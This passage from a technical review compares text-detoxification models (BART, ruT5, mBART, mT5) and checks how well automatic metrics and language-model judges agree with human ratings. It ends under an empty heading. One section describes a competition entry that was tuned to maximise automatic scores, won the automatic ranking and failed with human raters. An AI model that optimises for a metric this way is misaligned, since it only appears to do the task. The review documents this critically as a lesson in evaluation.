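| ruT5-clean | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.71 (4) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.63 (2) |
| ruT5 baseline | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.56 (7) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.61 (3) |
| ruT5-large | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.78 (3) | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.60 (4) |
| lewis | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.66 (5) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.58 (5) |
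| ruPrompts-plus | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.54 (8) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.57 (6) |
| ruT5-finetune | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 (2) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.56 (7) |
| ruT5-preproc | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.52 (10) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.51 (8) |
| ruGPT3-XL | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.61 (6) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 (9) |
| ruPrompts | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.53 (9) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.49 (10) |
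| ruGPT3-filter | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 (12) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.45 (11) |
| RoBERTa-replace | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.44 (13) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.17 (12) |
| Delete | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.41 (14) | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.16 (13) |
| Duplicate | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 (15) | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 (14) |
| adversarial | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 (1) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.02 (15) |

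The entries whose names start with "ruT5" are fine-tuned versions of that model. The lewis entry also uses ruT5, but only to fill in words after another network has marked which ones to keep, replace or delete. The ruGPT3 and ruPrompts entries use a Russian GPT model, and RoBERTa-replace swaps single words, much as condBERT does.

ruT5 does well at this task by human ratings. The plain baseline came third out of 15, and Logacheva and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the best system, ruT5-clean. On the automatic J score, the same baseline is middling, 0.31 behind the winner.

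The adversarial entry won. Its team generated artificial sentences, kept those with the highest automatic scores and added them to the training data. The resulting model scored at least 0.94 on every automatic measure, but human raters judged that 13% of its outputs kept the meaning and 2% were acceptable overall, a worse result than returning the toxic input unchanged.

Two other teams also used the automatic scores while building their systems, though less aggressively. The ruT5-finetune team trained only on pairs that scored above 0.5 on all three measures. The ruT5-large team generated 20 candidates per sentence and submitted the one with the highest J. These entries beat the baseline by 0.26 and 0.22 on automatic J, but the gains disappeared in the human evaluation, where they scored 0.05 and 0.01 below it. Those small gaps may be noise, and the teams also made other changes, such as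 using a larger model.

The automatic metrics underrate the human references. Ten of the 14 systems scored higher than the references on these metrics, but none did with human judges. The references' automatic SIM score, 0.72, is the lowest of all 15 entries, although raters found that they kept the meaning as often as the ruT5 baseline did. People probably reword more than the systems do, which makes the embeddings of the source and the rewrite less similar.

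The raters rejected 35% of the human-written references. Crowd workers had already approved these rewrites for meaning and the absence of toxicity while building the corpus, but the new raters found 11% of them toxic and 18% different in meaning. A system with a human J of 0.6 is therefore close to the practical maximum on this test, since the references themselves score only 0.65.

### How far the scores agree

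Logacheva and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers calculated it for the 15 entries' average scores and for individual sentences.

| Automatic score against its human counterpart | Between entries | Between sentences |
|---|---|---|
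| STA | 0.376 | 0.418 |
| SIM | 0.031 | 0.251 |
| FL | 0.288 | 0.015 |
| J | 0.350 | 0.141 |

With only 15 entries, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so none of the figures in the first column is good evidence of agreement. The sentence-level correlations are based on far more data, and the one for fluency is practically zero (0.015). Disagreement among the raters limits how high these correlations can go, but it can't explain a value that low.

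Entries with a high automatic SIM tended to have a low human STA (−0.776), which is the only strong correlation automatic SIM has. The easiest way to stay close to the source is to leave the insult in, as Duplicate does, so this score partly measures copying.

The figure of 0.350 for J is low mostly because of two entries, the adversarial one and the human references. Recalculated from the published scores, it rises to 0.66 without the adversarial entry and to 0.82 without either. Among ordinary systems, automatic J separated the good from the bad fairly well, and Delete and Duplicate came near the bottom by both measures.

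Automatic J was much worse at ranking the good systems. For the six that people rated highest, the same calculation gives −0.14. Their human scores run only from 0.56 to 0.63, so the human order is uncertain, but automatic J doesn't help to choose between them.

Logacheva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating sentence-level correlations separately for each system. Automatic and human toxicity scores agreed best for Delete and RoBERTa-replace, which edit only single words, and worst for the adversarial entry and the human references. SIM also worked best for RoBERTa-replace, which leaves most words unchanged, so that comparing meanings amounts to matching words. The ruT5 models paraphrase more freely, and their fluency was harder to score. The automatic measures were thus least reliable for the better models, which researchers most want to compare.

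ChrF was the best single substitute for human judges when comparing entries, with a correlation of 0.735 with human J. It counts the short character sequences that a rewrite shares with a human-written one, but it doesn't measure style. Duplicate scored 0.56 on ChrF and the ruT5 baseline 0.57, because a toxic sentence and its neutral version are mostly the same text.

In their abstract, Logacheva and colleagues also recommend BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, as a rough stand-in for human judges. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a second set of Spearman correlations, calculated from the systems' ranks, in which BERTScore reaches 0.661 while ChrF drops to 0.325 and J to 0.178. Spearman's method converts scores to ranks anyway, so both sets should give the same figures for ChrF and J. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the first set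 of figures, not the second.

### The revised Russian scores of 2023

Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues introduced new automatic measures for Russian in 2023, in the cross-lingual study for which they also trained mBART-50. They compared the old and new measures with human ratings, once by pooling the scores of all systems and once by ranking the systems.

| Measure | Pooled scores, old | Pooled scores, new | Rankings, old | Rankings, new |
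|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.235 | 0.811 |
| SIM | 0.124 | 0.244 | 0.015 | 0.732 |
| FL | −0.011 | 0.354 | 0.024 | 0.868 |
| J | 0.106 | 0.482 | 0.231 | 0.802 |

Every measure improved. The new J ranks systems in roughly the right order, which the old one did not. SIM remains weak in the pooled comparison, so a low SIM score for one sentence is still poor evidence that its meaning has changed.

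The change also splits the Russian results into two groups. A J score from 2022 and one from 2023 may use the same test sentences but come from different scoring networks, so a difference between them is not reliable evidence about the models.

### Similarity to the source can't recognise a content error

The copying problem with SIM has a logical cause, which Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, set out. A measure of similarity to the source drops whenever the text changes, whether the change removes an insult or a fact. Take two more rewrites of the sentence about the mayor:

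- "According to the mayor, he'll have the bridge repaired by Friday."
- "The mayor told us this person would fix the road by Friday."

The second rewrite could easily get a higher similarity score because its wording is closer to the source, even though it fixes the wrong thing.

Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 rewrites, some based on toxic sentences from ParaDetox. For each source sentence, they wrote or generated one output that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. Many similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgement on this set, although they had looked reasonable on older data. Human raters agreed closely on content, with an alpha of 0.768, compared with 0.448 in the Russian competition, so people seem to agree much better when the errors are clear-cut.

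Their alternative asks a language model how probable each token of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The content score is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat)),

where n is the number of tokens in the rewrite. "Person" is plausible as a politer word for "idiot", so it costs little. "Road" is improbable under all three instructions and pulls the score down. This gives a measure a way to tell the removal of an insult from a mistake, which cosine similarity lacks.

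### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to show a large language model both sentences and ask it to judge the rewrite. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, tested this on rewrites by fine-tuned BART models and several chatbots. They report Pearson correlations with human ratings, calculated from the scores themselves instead of their order. These are the results for English detoxification, with one commonly used measure for each quality.

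| What people rated | Common automatic measure | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.36 (classifier) | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Content | 0.28 (cosine similarity) | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fluency | 0.06 (GPT-2 perplexity) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Overall | −0.04 (combined) | 0.65 | 0.18 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The combined score used perplexity instead of an acceptability classifier, so the −0.04 doesn't apply directly to J. GPT-4 still has a large advantage, except on fluency, where no metric worked. In Hindi, however, cosine similarity followed human judgements of content more closely than GPT-4 did (0.59 against 0.46).

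Llama-3.1 8B was a poor judge in that study, but it improves a lot with training. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* fine-tuned the same model on human ratings of 14 systems from PAN's 2024 contest and tested it on six others. It agreed with people on toxicity better than any other method did in five of nine languages, and on content it was at or near the top in all but two. Its agreement on fluency was best in English and much weaker in most other languages.

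Human evaluation in that contest was less strict than in RUSSE-2022. Raters saw the original and the rewrite and said which was more toxic. A rewrite that swaps a vicious insult for a mild one can be rated less toxic than the original, but it would have failed in RUSSE-2022 for open aggression. The automatic J also differed, because the contest used ChrF to measure fluency. ChrF had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in five of the nine languages, including English, and the contest's J matched human judgments less closely than the two newer combinations did in all nine.

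*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* proposes new measures that compare each rewrite with both the input and a human reference. The toxicity score is 0 if the rewrite looks more toxic than the input and 1 if it looks at least as neutral as the reference. Fluency is scored by XCOMET, a network for rating translations. The content score gives a weight of 0.4 to similarity with the input and 0.6 to similarity with the reference. This weighting had mixed results, since similarity to the input alone agreed better with human raters in five languages. The raters may also have favoured rewrites that stayed close to the input. All of these scores need a human rewrite of every sentence, so they can rank systems on a test set but can't score a rewrite of a new comment.

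Even within Russian, results differ on whether classifier-based scores or language models are better judges. On the Russian part of the 2024 data, nearly all the language models judged toxicity better than the new classifier-based score, but on the RUSSE-2022 data, a new classifier-based score beat both language models tested.

A system's ranking can also change with the scoring method. After PAN's 2025 contest, the organisers re-scored every entry with a language model trained on human preferences between pairs of rewrites. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) reports that one system, which had ranked first in several languages under the original scores, fell to third in both groups of languages under the new ones. We can't tell from the two rankings alone which is right.

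Model judges are also asked for different ratings. *AEGIS* (2026) has its judge rate from 1 to 5 how well a rewrite keeps the meaning and removes offensive expressions. A rewrite that removes only some of the offensive expressions gets a 3, where RUSSE-2022 would give it a 0. Averages on the two scales therefore aren't comparable, and rewrites with a respectable average on the five-point scale can still contain many insults.

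*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) compared prompts that point out the toxic words with prompts that ask for a general rewrite. Model judges and people both preferred the general rewrites overall, but their preferences followed different patterns across the separate parts of the study. The researchers therefore kept the human ratings as the standard and used the model judges only as a diagnostic.

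## English and Russian results compared

Researchers published same-language scores for all four models between 2022 and 2024, but the scores are not on one scale. A fine-tuned BART has an automatic J of 0.68 in its original 2022 study and 0.458 in the 2023 cross-lingual study. A drop that large almost certainly comes from the scoring networks rather than the model.

Scores from different studies are comparable only if their baselines agree, and often they don't. The Delete baseline is a quick way to check because it involves no training. In Russian, it scores 0.41 in RUSSE-2022 but only 0.194 in the documentation that Logacheva, Dementieva and Moskovskiy wrote for MERA's ruDetox. ruT5-base scores 0.56 in RUSSE-2022 and 0.401 in the ruDetox documentation. The documentation also lists ruT5-base among unsupervised models, which is odd because it can't rewrite text until it is fine-tuned.

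### BART in English

Logacheva and colleagues trained BART on several sets of pairs and tested it on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences. Six NLP researchers then rated five systems' output on 200 of those sentences, with three raters per sentence. Their agreement was higher than the Russian crowd workers', with an alpha of 0.64 to 0.68 depending on the measure. BART's strongest competitor was ParaGeDi, which needs no pairs. It generates a paraphrase while other language models, trained to recognise style, adjust the probabilities of its words.

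| System | Automatic STA | SIM | FL | J | Human STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.785 | 0.445 | 0.365 | 0.21 |
| condBERT | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.935 | 0.250 | 0.615 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.930 | 0.415 | 0.870 | 0.37 |
| BART, all of ParaDetox | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.830 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.76 |
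| BART, one rewrite per toxic sentence | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | – | – | – | – |
| BART, 1,000 ParaDetox pairs | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.62 | – | – | – | – |
| BART, 1,393 checked ParaNMT pairs | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.750 | 0.705 | 0.960 | 0.50 |
| BART, 500,000 unchecked ParaNMT pairs | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.48 | – | – | – | – |
| Human references | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 | – | – | – | – |

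BART leads ParaGeDi by 0.06 on automatic J but by 0.39 with human raters, who judged twice as many of its rewrites acceptable. Nearly all of the difference is in how well the models preserve content. Raters found that BART kept the meaning in 92.5% of cases and ParaGeDi in 41.5%, while the embedding-based scores are much closer, at 0.86 and 0.71. For the test sentence "f*ck you, i wont do what you tell me", BART writes "I won't do what you tell me", while ParaGeDi writes "Fick, I'll do what you say", which reverses the meaning and contains a German swear word.

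BART has the best overall results because it rarely damages the sentence. CondBERT and ParaGeDi remove more insults but lose the message more than half the time. Human raters judged 34 of BART's 200 rewrites to be still toxic, compared with 14 for ParaGeDi. Those 34 make up most of the 48 sentences on which BART failed overall.

### How many pairs BART needs

Training on 1,000 pairs raises BART's automatic STA from 0.01 to 0.83. The remaining pairs add another 0.06, and content and fluency hardly change. At ParaDetox's price of about seven cents per usable sentence, 1,000 pairs would cost roughly $70, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a detoxifier in a language without a corpus.

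The kind of training pairs matters more than the number. Training on half a million ParaNMT pairs that only a program had filtered gave a J of 0.48, while 1,393 pairs that people had approved gave 0.55. Training on 1,000 ParaDetox pairs gave a higher J than either. One likely reason is that ParaNMT's neutral sentences differ from the toxic ones by 2.54 edits on average, nearly twice as many as in ParaDetox. The other is that the test sentences come from the same sources as ParaDetox, so a model trained on ParaDetox has already been trained on similar comments.

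No human raters scored the 1,000-pair model, and Logacheva and colleagues say the result needs more investigation. The nearest substitute is the human score for the model trained on 1,393 ParaNMT pairs. That score, 0.50, is higher than that of every system trained without pairs, so a small parallel corpus seems worth having. But it is far below the 0.76 that BART reached with all of ParaDetox, and the ratings can't show how much of that gap is due to the amount of data and how much to its type.

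Extra rewrites of the same toxic sentence make little difference to BART's results. Logacheva and colleagues describe its performance as the same with one rewrite per sentence as with up to three, although J is 0.65 in one case and 0.68 in the other.

### BART against mBART

In the 2023 cross-lingual study, mBART trained on English pairs has an automatic J of 0.418, compared with 0.458 for BART. BART, the English model, scores higher even though it is smaller, assuming the study used the group's released BART, which is the base version.

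Two studies from 2022 allow a second comparison because they use the same scale. *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* gives Delete and condBERT exactly the same English scores as the ParaDetox study, including every component score. On that scale, BART scores 0.68 and the best mBART trained only on English scores 0.617. BART is again ahead, by slightly more than in 2023. Both scores are automatic, though, and automatic scoring also puts condBERT (0.62) level with mBART, which is hard to believe given that human raters accepted only 15% of condBERT's rewrites.

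### One recipe for all the Russian models

Zmitrovich and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of ruT5, mBART and mT5, because they fine-tuned all the models on the RUSSE-2022 data with the same settings. They trained each model for five epochs and generated output with a beam size of 5. The scores for Duplicate, Delete and the human references match the competition's apart from rounding, so the scale should be the same. Here the scores run from 0 to 100, and ChrF measures character overlap with a human-written rewrite.

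| Model | Parameters | STA | SIM | FL | J | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruT5-base | 222 million | 80.0 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| ruT5-large | 737 million | 78.8 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| mBART-50 | about 680 million | 81.4 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| mT5-base | 580 million | 61.5 | 86.4 | 83.1 | 42.8 | 54.9 |
| mT5-large | 1.2 billion | 77.4 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
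| Human references | – | 85.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 49.0 | 77.0 |
| Delete | – | 55.8 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 40.6 | 52.6 |
| Duplicate | – | 24.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 |

mT5-base edits too little. Its STA is only 5.7 points above Delete's, and its high SIM is what one would expect from a model that leaves many sentences nearly alone. Its J is also barely better than Delete's, which is a poor return on 580 million parameters.

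mBART has the opposite profile. It removes slightly more toxicity than ruT5-base but scores 4.4 points lower on SIM and 3.3 lower on fluency. That doesn't prove that it edits too much, because the human references have an even lower SIM and people rated them best of all. In fact, mBART's three component scores are closer to those of the references than any other model's in the table. But if mBART were making the changes that people make, its output should overlap with theirs, and its ChrF of 53.6 is the lowest of the five fine-tuned models and lower than the score for copying the input. So mBART changes more of the sentence than ruT5 does, and the extra changes are mostly not the ones that a person would choose. Synonyms could account for some of this, since ChrF penalises a good rewrite in different words.

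*MultiParaDetox* supports the same conclusion. It reports an STA of 0.772, a SIM of 0.750, an FL of 0.781 and a J of 0.492 for an mBART fine-tuned on Russian pairs. The paper describes a different fluency measure, based on perplexity, but its Russian baselines have practically the same scores as the competition's, so it may have used the competition's measure. Whichever measure it used, mBART again has a fairly high STA and a SIM well below 0.8.

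These results do not fit well with the hypothesis that mBART's pretraining on rebuilding whole texts makes it leave more insults in place than mT5. When trained the same way, mBART copied less than mT5-base. Zmitrovich and colleagues also tested the models on simplifying Russian sentences, and mBART again changed its input the most. Its output had a BERTScore of about 0.95 against the source, while mT5 and ruT5 scored 0.99 or 1.0. All of them copied heavily on that task, and ruT5-base returned its input unchanged. If whole-text pretraining does encourage copying, five passes through the detoxification data were enough to hide the effect.

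### Monolingual pretraining or size?

ruT5-base beats mT5-base by 12.5 points of J with less than half the parameters. However, mT5's extra parameters are nearly all vocabulary. mT5-base keeps 768 numbers for each of its 250,000 tokens, once for reading and once for writing, which takes up about 384 million parameters. Without them it has just under 200 million. ruT5-base has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and also comes to just under 200 million without it. The two networks are thus about the same size where it counts, and they learned from similar pretraining exercises. What differs most is that one spent all its pretraining on Russian and the other divided it among 101 languages.

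The advantage of pretraining on Russian alone disappears in the large versions, which casts doubt on monolingual pretraining as the explanation. The two models are also close in size here, at roughly 700 million parameters each without the vocabulary, but mT5 scores 56.7 and ruT5 54.4.

mT5 gains 13.9 points between the base and large versions, while ruT5 loses 0.9. One plausible explanation is that ruT5-base already models Russian well enough for this task, so a larger network doesn't help, whereas mT5-base has too little capacity for each of its languages. Another possibility is that mT5-base needed more than five training passes to learn to write whole sentences, and that a larger network learns this sooner. Zmitrovich and colleagues used one training length for all the models, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

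Each sentence's score lies between 0 and 1, so a J near 0.55 on the competition's 875 test sentences has a margin of error of at most 3.3 points in either direction. The 12.5-point gap between the base models is therefore real for these training runs. The 2.3-point gap between mT5-large and ruT5-large could easily be chance, and ruT5-base, ruT5-large and mT5-large should count as tied. mBART's 3.8-point deficit against ruT5-base falls somewhere between these two cases. The margin covers only the choice of test sentences, not variation between training runs, and there seems to have been just one run per model.

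FRED-T5-XL, another Russian model, got the highest score in the study, 58.5. It has 1.74 billion parameters and was pretrained to fill short gaps, fill long gaps and continue a text. A Russian-only model can thus still beat mT5-large, though only by 1.8 points and with different pretraining tasks.

Automatic J underrates the human references, so Zmitrovich and colleagues are too generous to their models when they use it to conclude that the models match human performance on detoxification. The comparison's large gaps and its STA and SIM profiles are more useful than its exact ranking.

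### Does mBART beat mT5?

*Exploring Cross-lingual Text Detoxification with Large Multilingual Language Models* (Moskovskiy, Dementieva and Panchenko, 2022) reports that mBART does better than mT5 in both English and Russian. It is the workshop version of the cross-lingual study cited earlier under a slightly different title. The researchers trained some models on one language and others on both. For joint training they mostly used 10,000 pairs, split equally between English and Russian, but they also trained one mT5-base on every pair they had. Each row for single-language training combines the results of two separately trained models, one English and one Russian.

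| Training data | Model | English STA | SIM | J | Russian STA | SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | mT5-small | 0.844 | 0.858 | 0.591 | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.363 |
| One language | mT5-base | 0.860 | 0.834 | 0.587 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.454 |
| One language | mBART, 3,000 steps | 0.842 | 0.856 | 0.617 | 0.699 | 0.778 | 0.475 |
| One language | mBART, 5,000 steps | 0.857 | 0.840 | 0.616 | 0.724 | 0.746 | 0.457 |
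| Both, equal amounts | mT5-small | 0.826 | 0.841 | 0.513 | 0.745 | 0.705 | 0.428 |
| Both, equal amounts | mT5-base | 0.833 | 0.826 | 0.556 | 0.772 | 0.676 | 0.430 |
| Both, equal amounts | mBART, 5,000 steps | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.640 | 0.685 | 0.778 | 0.449 |
| Both, all pairs | mT5-base | 0.893 | 0.787 | 0.657 | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.430 |

The claim holds when the amounts of data are equal. mBART scores much higher in English (0.640 to 0.556) and slightly higher in Russian (0.449 to 0.430). When the models train on one language, the best version of mBART also scores higher than the best version of the other model, by 0.026 in English and 0.021 in Russian.

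mBART does not outperform mT5-base in English when mT5-base is trained on all the English pairs, where it reaches 0.657. This comparison isn't fair, since mBART was not trained on the same data. The table shows only that mBART performs better when trained on few pairs and that mT5 can catch up in English with more.

There is some reason to doubt even the 0.657. The retrained mT5-base matches all four Russian scores of the earlier one to within 0.001, although its training data had changed considerably, and retrained networks rarely score so similarly. Its English fluency rises from 0.830 to 0.942, well above the 0.88 of the human references in the ParaDetox study. Both results could be genuine, but the table could also contain an error, and the ACL Anthology lists three versions of the paper. The researchers also say they report only the best results for each model. They tried mBART at four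 training lengths and mT5 at one, so mBART had more chances to score well by luck.

Zmitrovich and colleagues' results don't support the claim as a general rule for Russian, because whether mBART or mT5 is better depends on the size of mT5. Their mBART (51.5) scores higher than mT5-base (42.8) but lower than mT5-large (56.7).

The two studies also differ on which model edits more. After joint training in the 2022 study, mT5-base has the higher Russian STA and mBART the higher SIM, the reverse of what Zmitrovich and colleagues found. mT5 had 40,000 training steps in the earlier study, far more than five passes through the Russian pairs would take, and the two studies started from different mBART checkpoints. How much a model changes the text depends on its training as much as on its architecture, so it makes little sense to say that either model generally edits more.

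### Training on English and Russian together

A single model for both languages would be cheaper to run than two, and training pairs in one language might improve results in the other. In the table, the joint models do not consistently score higher or lower than their one-language counterparts. At 5,000 steps, joint training raises mBART's J by 0.024 in English and lowers it by 0.008 in Russian. It lowers mT5-base's J by 0.031 in English and 0.024 in Russian. For mT5-small, J falls by 0.078 in English and rises by 0.065 in Russian.

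When trained on Russian alone, mT5-small removed little toxicity. Its STA was 0.559, barely above Delete's 0.532 in the same study. Adding English pairs raised STA to 0.745 but lowered SIM from 0.822 to 0.705. The English examples seem to have taught a weak model to make edits, but not careful ones.

Joint training may have lowered some English scores partly because the models saw fewer English pairs. If the English-only models trained on all 18,777 English pairs, as Moskovskiy and colleagues imply, the joint models trained on equal amounts of English and Russian saw only about a quarter as many, which makes mBART's small gain more impressive. mT5-base reached 0.657 when trained on all the pairs in both languages, against 0.587 when trained on English alone. If the 0.657 figure is right, the Russian pairs were quite helpful for English.

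*MultiParaDetox* also tested joint training, using one mBART trained on English, Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish pairs. The paper calls its results "on par with monolingual models". The joint model's J of 0.456 is a single figure for all the languages, while the separate models have 0.492 in Russian, 0.511 in Ukrainian and 0.239 in Spanish, with no separate figure for English. It is therefore unclear whether Russian got better or worse. Joint training evidently didn't cause a severe drop in quality, but the published scores don't support a much stronger conclusion.

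### What people have rated

Human ratings of models trained and tested in the same language cover BART in English and ruT5 in Russian, where the plain ruT5 baseline reached a J of 0.61. There appear to be none for mBART or mT5. Zmitrovich and colleagues, *MultiParaDetox* and the 2022 cross-lingual study give only automatic scores for these two models, and Zmitrovich and colleagues recommend a side-by-side human comparison as future work. Going by Logacheva and colleagues' descriptions, no RUSSE-2022 entry used either model.

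*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes human ratings of 100 sentences per language. Its mT5 baseline was the much larger XL version, fine-tuned on nine languages at once, so a rating of it wouldn't answer the question either.

Samples of this size also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose people rate 50 rewrites and accept 45, for a human J of 0.90. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true acceptance rates that fit such a result with 95% confidence:

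(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of sentences and z = 1.96. With p = 0.90 and n = 50, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96. At the bottom of that range the model fails on one sentence in five, and at the top on one in 25.

| Human J | Sentences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 0.76 (BART) | 200 | 0.70 to 0.81 |
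| 0.37 (ParaGeDi) | 200 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

The intervals for BART and ParaGeDi are far apart, so 200 sentences were more than enough to show that BART is better. The gaps among the four models are much smaller. To have an 80% chance of telling apart two models with true human scores of 0.60 and 0.65, researchers would need nearly 1,500 rated sentences for each, or somewhat fewer if both models rewrite the same sentences. With only 50 sentences, a model whose rewrites people accept 80% of the time could easily score higher than one whose rewrites they accept 90% of the time.

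## Insults that survive the rewrite

The most common fault that human raters find in rewrites by BART and ruT5 is leftover toxicity. Sometimes the model leaves the offensive word in place. It may also replace the word with a milder insult, or remove the swearing but still express contempt in ordinary words.

### How often it happens

Both models have human ratings from two studies. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

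| Model | Ratings | Rewrites | Still toxic | Interval | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | ParaDetox, 2022 | 200 | 17% | 12% to 23% | 7.5% |
| BART | Cross-lingual study, 2023 | 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% | 4% |
| ruT5 | RUSSE-2022 | 875 | 21% | 18% to 24% | 18% |
| ruT5 | Cross-lingual study, 2023 | 50 | 16% | 8% to 29% | 4% |

Toxicity is the bigger problem in every row, though by only one sentence in BART's 2023 sample. BART's drop from 17% to 6% could be due to chance, more lenient raters or both.

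The Russian figure slightly understates the problem because some test sentences were harmless to begin with. Logacheva and colleagues also had raters judge the unchanged inputs, and 11% passed as non-toxic. If ruT5 made none of these toxic, the 21% of its outputs that were toxic amount to about 24% of the sentences that people considered toxic. The larger ruT5 entry left more outputs toxic, 27%, perhaps because its team selected rewrites by automatic J, which rewards similarity to the source.

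These ratings all use test sentences from the same sources as the training pairs. In *DetoxLLM*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) ran the ParaDetox BART on text from elsewhere, including Facebook, YouTube, Fox News comments and the far-right forum Stormfront. The ParaDetox classifier rated 10% of BART's outputs as toxic on the ParaDetox test set, compared with an average of 32% on seven other sources. The rate was highest, at 76%, on HateCheck, a set of artificial sentences for testing hate-speech detectors. Human raters found that only 41% of the model's rewrites of detoxifiable texts from the mixed sources were both non-toxic and faithful. The 17% therefore applies to comments similar to the training data, and a detoxifier could do much worse on a new platform.

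### Offensive words left in place

One Russian comment opens with a vulgar word for lies or nonsense, then says that a planted story is aimed at "stupid rednecks". In the English translation by Dementieva and colleagues, ruT5's output still opens with "bullsh*t", but "stupid rednecks" has become "stupid people".

The model edited the other end of the same comment, so a general tendency to copy the input doesn't explain this well. The same released model can also replace vulgar words for nonsense, since it turns a different one into the clean "бред". The surviving word may be rarer in the training pairs. It is also a one-word sentence, so deleting it would leave nothing of that sentence. The output would also be the same if the model split its probability among several neutral replacements, leaving the original word as the most likely single choice. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation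 is right.

The evidence of missing vocabulary is clearer for two older systems, condBERT and ParaGeDi. In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave both systems a sentence about refusing food "touched by a m*ng", a slur against disabled people. CondBERT kept the slur, and ParaGeDi changed it to "monk". Both had learned what toxicity looks like from Jigsaw comments, where this slang is probably rare. BART and ruT5 presumably make the same errors with slang that their training pairs don't cover, but Hallinan and colleagues didn't test them.

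HateCheck provides the best evidence of copying. The ParaDetox BART made only 24% of the HateCheck sentences non-toxic, and its outputs stayed very close to the inputs (content similarity 0.88, BERTScore 0.98). It seems to have returned many sentences nearly unchanged. Both BART's pretraining and training pairs with small edits encourage copying, and Khondaker and colleagues' results, averaged over the seven outside sources, make it possible to compare the two.

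| Model | Training pairs | Non-toxic outputs | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | ParaDetox | 68% | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | ParaDetox | 73% | 0.85 |
| BART | Khondaker and colleagues' own | 89% | 0.66 |

A much larger model of a different design does only slightly better than BART when trained on the same pairs. Changing the training pairs helps much more. ChatGPT wrote the new pairs, which include rewrites of sentences that nobody could detoxify without altering the message. BART learned from these pairs to make more changes, which removed more toxicity and probably more meaning too. So BART's pretraining does not prevent it from learning to remove insults.

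Replacements outnumber deletions in ParaDetox, so Khondaker and colleagues are only partly right to attribute the ParaDetox model's caution to pairs that often merely delete strong words. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the edits in 1,000 pairs per language. It classed 60% of the English edits as rephrasing and 27% as deletion, compared with 71% and 23% in Russian. From such pairs, a model mostly learns to make small repairs at obviously offensive spots, and it learns little about what to change when it can't find one.

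Even systems that check for leftover toxic words miss some. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, took English ParaDetox sentences that each contained a listed harmful term and had a small language model rewrite each one three ways. The same model then acted as a critic, and if it found toxic words in the chosen rewrite, the system tried once more to remove them. On 100 test sentences, each run three times, about 12% of the final outputs still contained a word from the toxicity list used for scoring. A listed word isn't always an insult, so some of these outputs may be harmless. But the critic, like the rewriter, can only catch words it recognises as toxic.

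### Disguised spellings

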